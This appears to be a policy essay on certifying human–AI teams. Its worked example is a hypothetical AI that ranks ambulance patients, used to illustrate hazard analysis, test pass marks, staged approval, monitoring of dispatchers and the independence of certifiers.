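| Airliners | The airplane's design | Licensed pilots | Simulator sessions for some crew responses | Accidents and incidents | An order from the regulator | FAA, in the US |
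| Nuclear control rooms | The plant's design and staffing | Licensed operators | Whole crews in a simulator | Operators' performance, for the plant's life | Signs that a change has made the plant less safe | NRC |
| Driver assistance under UN rules | A model of car | Anyone with a driving licence | A few checks, with no set number of drivers | Serious crashes, distance driven | A change to the system | National vehicle authorities |
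| High-risk AI in the EU | The AI system | Overseers whom the deployer picks | None explicitly required | Performance data, serious incidents | A substantial modification | Usually the provider |
| Utah's prescribing pilots | One company's AI, for certain medicines | Doctors | Doctors' agreement with the AI on real cases | Samples of prescriptions | The state's decision | The state |
| Patriot | The missile system | Soldiers | Army trials, some of which planners made easier | Incidents in war and in tests | Commanders' orders | US Army |

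In all six cases, the approval process examines the machine more closely than the people, and most of the processes rely on an untested assumption about what a person will do. Most of these approvals can be reopened after a change to the machine, but few can be after a change in the people, although nuclear plants are supposed to watch for such changes.

Trained crews and the public need different certification regimes. NuScale could choose, train and retest its operators, but it had too few of them for its test to show how much crews vary. A car maker can test thousands of drivers, but it can't control who buys the car or how carefully they watch the road a year later. An authority can put conditions on the people in a trained crew, such as a qualification test, but for the public it has to put the conditions on the machine. The test then has to include the less suitable buyers.

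The cases also differ in when regulators act. The NRC wants evidence before a plant runs, while US auto regulators let driver assistance go on sale and correct problems afterwards. Later correction can work if failures are easy to see, someone is required to report them, and the first few do limited harm. Even then it is slow. Tesla's recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation.

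Many failures in ambulance dispatch are hard to see. If a patient with internal bleeding dies because the ambulance went to a less urgent call, the death may look like the result of the bleeding alone. A dispatch AI therefore needs a demanding test before use. It also needs measurements during use that don't depend on someone noticing a bad outcome, because no test beforehand would have revealed the loss of skill that Polish doctors may have suffered after months of working with AI.

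### What the certificate would cover

Suppose a regional ambulance service has 60 dispatchers and often has more patients waiting than ambulances. It wants an AI that reads the call notes and ranks the waiting patients by urgency. The dispatcher treats the ranking as advice and decides who gets the next ambulance. Dispatchers across the service make about 40,000 of these decisions a year. All figures and thresholds in this hypothetical example are illustrative.

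| Part of the team | What the certificate specifies |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3.2, which does not learn in service |
| Screen | The ranked list, a short reason for each patient's place, and a way to choose someone else |
| Staffing | At most ten waiting patients per dispatcher, and a senior nurse on every shift |
| Training | Two days with the AI, a qualification test, and regular practice without it |
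| Operating limits | Lower-priority calls in the local language, but not during major incidents |

The developer and the ambulance service would have to hold the certificate jointly, because the developer controls the model and the screen but only the service controls staffing and training. The assessment under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers only the provider's system.

### Hazards between the person and the AI

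The next step is to look for ways a sound model and a competent dispatcher could fail together. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a method for doing this while the design is still easy to change.

The analyst draws the person's activities and the machine's in parallel lanes, each a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. An arrow from one lane to the other marks a point where the two interact and could therefore fail each other. For each arrow, the analyst adapts a standard list of failures to the job and traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

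Part of the list concerns the person, who may use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The rest concerns the machine:

- *Accuracy:* how often its output is acceptable.
- *Bias:* whether its errors follow a pattern.
- *Variability:* whether the same input always gets the same output.
- *Stability:* whether a small change in the input can change the output a lot.
- *Uncertainty:* whether it takes account of doubtful inputs and reports its own doubt.
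- *Robustness:* whether it gets worse gradually, not suddenly, near the edge of its operating limits.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented AI that tells air traffic controllers where to fit an unplanned arrival into the landing order. If controllers can't understand a recommendation in time, they may start ignoring the AI altogether or following it without understanding. Dispatchers ranking patients could fail in similar ways.

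| What could go wrong | Effect on the team | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The order changes every time someone adds a note (stability) | Dispatchers stop looking at the list | Reorder only when the scores clearly differ |
| Patients rank too low if the caller struggles with the language (bias) | They wait longer, and nothing on the screen looks odd | Leave such calls out until tests cover them |
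| A ranking based on 20 seconds of conversation looks as firm as one based on five minutes (uncertainty) | Dispatchers rely on a guess | Mark early rankings as provisional |
| A dispatcher exaggerates symptoms to move a patient up (abuse) | Other patients wait longer | Let dispatchers move patients directly and give a reason |

A component test would never reveal the exaggerated symptoms, because the model would rank the false notes correctly.

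The method finds hazards but doesn't estimate how likely they are, and its only published example doesn't use a real system. It should be quick to try, though. The hazard workshop for the runway assistant at Alicante took one day.

### The assurance case

Someone then has to turn the hazards into claims that tests can support. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process for the US Defense Department. The process is built around one top-level claim, that the system will achieve its purpose within its defined scope and throughout its life, without unacceptable risk.

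The process has three phases. To *prepare* for assurance, the developers break the top claim into smaller ones and decide what evidence each needs and who will review it. To *establish* assurance, they test the system, fix it and test it again until the people responsible accept the case. To *maintain* it, which is a condition of acceptance, they monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever they find a risk they may not have anticipated.

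A single case can catch problems that separate reviews miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe security testers who look for familiar software flaws and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanics. Both may approve the robot without asking whether a doctored image could make it move dangerously. Patriot had a similar gap between the people who fixed equipment and the people who trained crews.

The framework sets no thresholds and prescribes no test methods or responsibilities, so two programmes could follow it faithfully and demand very different evidence. It also includes little about people. The monitoring it suggests covers the algorithm, the environment, data drift, mishaps and the system's health. It includes feedback from operators but does not measure how well they catch errors, and the framework mentions operator training only as an example of what else a plan might include.

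For the ambulance service, the case therefore needs explicit claims about the dispatchers:

1. The model usually puts the most urgent patient first. (Evidence: past calls with known outcomes.)
2. Dispatchers choose better with the list than without it. (Evidence: a team test.)
3. They correct enough of its dangerous mistakes. (Evidence: planted errors.)
4. They can still do the job when it is switched off. (Evidence: regular tests without it.)
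5. The service will find out if any of this stops being true. (Evidence: a monitoring plan that somebody has tried out.)

### Working out the pass marks

The component test is easy to run because the developer can use the model on thousands of past calls. The model must be given only the notes as they stood when the dispatcher had to choose. Later notes may contain the ambulance crew's findings, which would reveal the answer.

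For the team test, each of the 60 dispatchers makes 40 simulated decisions, half with the list and half without, which gives 1,200 of each kind. In the Swedish dispatch trial, nurses chose correctly 5.8 percentage points more often with AI risk scores. A test needs about 1,050 decisions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large, so 60 dispatchers are just enough.

The pass mark for dangerous mistakes should follow from how much harm the service is willing to accept. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions a year, one of the waiting patients needs help at once although the call sounded minor. Without the AI, dispatchers send the ambulance to someone else in 100 of those cases. The certifier wants the AI to cut this to 80. In tests, the model ranks such patients first 90% of the time, and dispatchers follow it in 97% of those cases. If they correct a share r of its mistakes,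 the number of patients they miss each year is

1,000 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.97 − 0.10 × r) = 127 − 100r.

When r is 27%, the team misses 100 patients and the AI provides no benefit. Reducing missed patients to 80 requires an r of 47%, so the certifier sets the pass mark at 50%.

Testers can measure r by giving each dispatcher two planted errors, or 120 in all. If dispatchers correct half of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 59%, comfortably above the break-even point. Radiologists and programmers have often done worse than 50%, so a service could well fail on its first attempt.

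The same formula shows that the obvious remedy, training dispatchers to be more suspicious, could lead to more missed patients. If dispatchers followed only 95% of the model's correct rankings instead of 97%, the service would miss 18 more patients a year unless r rose by 18 percentage points to compensate. A guard might be safer, such as a fixed rule that keeps anyone with certain danger signs near the top of the list whatever the model's score. The rule would not help patients whose callers never mention those signs, and these may well be the patients whom both the model and the dispatcher misjudge.

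### Qualifying the dispatchers

The average can be good even if a few dispatchers never question the list, so each dispatcher also needs a test. The instructor could spread ten planted errors over several training sessions and pass anyone who corrects at least three. A dispatcher who corrects half of such errors on average would pass about 95% of the time, while one who corrects only one in ten would pass about 7% of the time.

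Those who fail would work without the AI while they get more practice. They would also have to show that they can rank patients unaided. Senior nurses and shift managers should join at least one drill in which the AI fails on a busy evening, since the second Patriot shootdown began with an order that headquarters and the batteries had not rehearsed.

### Widening the certificate in stages

This evidence falls well short of supporting a certificate covering every shift and every kind of call. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose replacing the single yes-or-no decision with a list of uses and the contexts in which each is permitted, which the authority revises as evidence arrives. They compare this with how the FDA approves drugs, first for limited uses under close oversight and then gradually for wider ones.

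They describe three stages of testing. *Early-phase testing* takes place in the laboratory and on models of the system. *Transitional testing* puts the system in real surroundings under tight control and deliberately exposes it to difficult situations to find out where it fails. In *confirmatory testing*, people use it for real within the permitted pairs, under close monitoring that the authority can relax over time. Some failures appear only at this stage, because untrained users may want something different from what the designers assumed. A surprise at any stage can send the system back to an earlier one.

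The licences that Tate and colleagues proposed for military systems also widen as evidence accumulates. Bakirtzis and colleagues add a mathematical model that engineers can build before the system exists and use to identify what they need to measure.

Their example is a delivery drone that has to land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, and might land on a delivery robot. The model has two unknowns, the chance of losing the connection and the chance of getting it back. If the two are equal, the drone completes its delivery without such an incident at least about 93% of the time. If field tests show that they differ, the engineers recalculate.

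The authority might permit flights only where the chance of losing the connection is at most 15%. A suburb could qualify, while a city centre, where concrete weakens the signal, might need more signal towers first. Alternatively, the designers could let the drone land on rooftops, where it can't hit the robot. The connection would then no longer matter for safety, though the drone might have to wait a long time for the robot to move.

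Nobody supervises the drone in this model, but the approach carries over to people if the unknown numbers describe them. For the ambulance service, an important unknown is how r changes with workload. Suppose the simulator gives 55% with five waiting patients, 50% with ten and 20% with twenty. By the formula, the team would miss 72, 77 and 107 patients a year. At twenty it would do worse than the 100 that dispatchers miss on their own, which is why the certificate stops at ten. (Dispatchers without the AI would probably also do worse with twenty patients waiting, so testers should measure that before anyone relies on the comparison.)

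| Stage | Permitted use and context | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The AI ranks real calls, but dispatchers don't see the list | Three months of results that match the component test |
| Supervised use | 15 qualified dispatchers, with a senior nurse watching the same list | 2,000 decisions with fewer than ten missed emergencies |
| Normal use | All qualified dispatchers, with up to ten patients waiting | None, but monitoring continues |
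| Wider use | Calls through interpreters, or more patients per dispatcher | A new team test for each |

Supervised use would take about ten weeks and can only reveal a large problem. The 2,000 decisions would include about 50 hidden emergencies, of which the team should miss about four. If it misses ten or more, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, the service should stop and investigate. Four misses instead of five would not show that the AI helps. That evidence has to come from the simulator and, later, from a full year of use.

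### Monitoring both halves

The service monitors the model by comparing the model's rankings with what doctors eventually diagnosed. The patient's condition when the ambulance arrives is a less reliable guide, because someone who waited too long will look more urgent than they did at the time of the call.

Monitoring the dispatchers is harder. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept the AI's advice. A sharp fall in overrides is worth investigating, but it may be because the model has improved. So the service also gives each dispatcher two planted errors every quarter, always in the simulator. With 120 results a quarter, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in r from 50% to 32%. At 32%, using the AI is still slightly better than not using it, so the service has some time to act.

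Twice a year, dispatchers also rank a set of simulated calls without the AI. The service needs to run this test before introducing the AI too, so that it has a baseline for the later results.

### When the certificate ends

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model version or a change to the screen | A retest that depends on how much has changed |
| A new dispatch protocol | A review of the operating limits |
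| More than ten patients per dispatcher on over 5% of shifts | More staff, or no AI on busy shifts |
| Fewer than 40% of planted errors corrected in a quarter | Retraining and a retest within a month |
| Fewer than 30% corrected | Suspension |
| Unaided accuracy down by five points | More shifts without the AI |
| A quarter of the dispatchers replaced since the last team test | A new team test that includes the newcomers |
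| A death that the ranking may have contributed to | An investigation, and a return to supervised use |
| Two years since the last full team test | The certificate expires |

If the true rate stayed at 50%, the 40% mark would cause a false alarm in only about 1% of quarters.

The expiry date covers changes that the other triggers miss, such as a slow shift in how callers describe their symptoms. It also shifts the burden of proof to the certificate holders, who have to show that the team still works. The authority can safely suspend a certificate only if dispatchers can manage without the AI, so testing their unaided skill protects that option.

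### Cost, small services and privacy

The British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and also sells certification, lists its charges for assessments under the EU's AI Act in *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025). A new client pays at least €6,535 for an application and €4,356 a day, for at least three days, for a review of the technical documentation. The minimum total is about €19,600, before small-company discounts and the separate audit of the company's quality system. The price list has no item for a test with users.

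Taking 60 dispatchers off their shifts for two days at, say, €400 a day would add €48,000, not counting the work of writing the cases and running the simulator. The team test would therefore cost much more than the minimum review of documents. That expense would be absurd for software that drafts the staff rota, and a sensible regime would exempt such software. For an AI that influences 40,000 ambulance decisions a year, €48,000 is about €1.20 per decision in the first year. Services with similar screens, staffing and training could also share a test.

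A small service has too few people for this kind of test. With 12 dispatchers, testers could still collect 120 results by giving each person ten planted errors, but results from the same person tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between them were 0.2, the 120 results would give about as much information as 43 independent ones, and a measured r of 50% could be anything from 35% to 65%. The low end of that range is only slightly above the break-even point of 27%, and ten errors each would make people more suspicious than usual. Small services would do better to test together, or to accept narrower operating limits and a stricter guard.

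Dispatchers could also object because the service would know how often each of them overruled the AI and how many planted errors they missed, and a manager could use this to discipline them. The monitoring could then cause the over-reliance it was meant to detect. Dispatchers who fear discipline may follow the list whenever they are in doubt, because agreeing with the computer is easier to defend.

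Managers should therefore see only group results. Individual results could go to an instructor who has no say over pay or promotion, and the service should delete them after a fixed time. Managers could then miss someone who has stopped checking the list, but repeating the individual qualification test every year would reduce that risk.

### Updates and the people exposed

A developer may release a new version every month, far more often than the service can test its dispatchers. As in the FDA's change control plans, the service could agree on the tests in advance. It would start by running its last 3,000 decisions through the new version.

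If the update puts a different patient first in fewer than 1% of the cases, clinicians can review all the changed cases, at most 30, and approve the update. Between 1% and 5%, a group of 20 dispatchers takes a short test built from the changed cases. Above 5%, the full team test is required unless the service skips the version.

Under this rule, each update has to be compared with the version in the last full team test, not with the previous month's, because eleven updates that each change 0.9% of decisions could together change almost 10%. Changes to the screen always need a test with users, because an update that gives the same ranking with more persuasive explanations would otherwise pass unnoticed. The contract should also require the developer to keep the certified version running, with urgent security fixes, until the service has approved the next one.

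A more serious objection is that staged approval experiments on the public. People who join drug trials normally agree to take part, but someone phoning for an ambulance can't weigh up whether an AI should rank the call. Bakirtzis and colleagues want designers to seek out difficult situations during transitional testing. That is reasonable for a drone in an industrial park, but unacceptable when the difficult situation is a patient with a hidden emergency.

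Part of the answer is to keep the difficult cases in the simulator and to start live use only where the team test has already shown an advantage. An independent board should be able to stop the trial, and it should see separate results for groups whose calls the AI may rank badly, since an average could hide harm to them. Some unknown risk would remain, but patients already bear a risk from current practice, in which the Swedish nurses chose the wrong patient more than a third of the time. Under these conditions, a careful trial seems easier to defend than banning the AI or installing it everywhere at once.

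### Who could certify, and who would pay

The UK technology ministry's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) counts over 524 firms in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assessors are a relatively small part of this market.

The roadmap considers three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance, which the accountants' institute ICAEW summarises in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). The government could certify or register individual professionals, certify particular procedures such as a bias audit, or have the national accreditation service, UKAS, accredit whole firms. Certifying procedures would bring some consistency quickly but could be too expensive for small firms. Accreditation depends on technical standards, few of which exist so far.

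The government chose to begin with the professionals because, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025), it thought the market was too young for general requirements that firms could be certified against. It has since set up a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information assessors need (BCS, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*). ICAEW lists the kinds of information the roadmap refers to, including the system's limits, inputs, outputs, algorithm and oversight arrangements. To assess the ambulance service, an assessor would also need staff rotas, training records and time with the dispatchers.

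BSI already sells several assessments. In October, Singal (2026) reported on the newest ones in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

- The language-model scheme tests a customer's adapted model and its outputs against measurable criteria, according to BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*.
- The risk scheme judges how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one product, using two recognised standards. BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* presents it as an option for products that need no compulsory assessment.
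- The biometric scheme checks high-risk systems, such as remote face recognition, against the EU's AI Act.

None of BSI's descriptions of these schemes mentions testing the people who use the AI. The omission matters most for remote biometric identification, where the Act generally relies on two people to confirm a match. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists training and qualifications for people who implement, manage or audit AI management systems, but not for those who work with an AI's advice.

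Germany's TÜV inspection companies will start a joint AI certification programme in 2027. *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) describes three certificates. The first covers basic quality and safety. The second adds site visits to check how the provider limits particular risks, and the third adds tests of properties such as how the system handles unexpected inputs. The published outline does not mention testing users, although the pilot customers included a police force and a nursing-care assistant, whose users would be well worth testing.

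Certifiers also need checking. National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers* reports on a new standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, and includes a BSI director's warning about a "wild west" of unchecked auditors. BSI later became the first body UKAS accredited to certify these systems, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). But these certificates cover how a company manages its AI, not how well people work with it.

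In BSI's scheme for the EU's AI Act, the applicant pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. BSI says it won't both advise and certify a client where the two might conflict. That removes one conflict of interest, but BSI still has a reason to keep its customers. The application fee is non-refundable, so BSI earns something even when it refuses a certificate, but it charges at least €2,720 a year for each certificate it has issued.

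In a German survey of 1,009 people that Hesse cites, 55% nevertheless said they would most trust independent testing organisations to check AI's safety, and 6% said manufacturers. The survey comes from the TÜV association, whose members sell such checks.

For the ambulance service, the health regulator could separate the payment from the choice of assessor. The developer and the service would pay a fixed fee into a common fund, whatever the result. The regulator would pick an accredited laboratory to run the team test, publish the results without dispatchers' names, and repeat a few tests itself to catch lenient laboratories. It would then make the decision, as the NRC does for control rooms. Few laboratories have a dispatch simulator and experience in testing AI, so they would probably need help from university hospitals and the ambulance services' own training centres with the tests for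 the first certificates.
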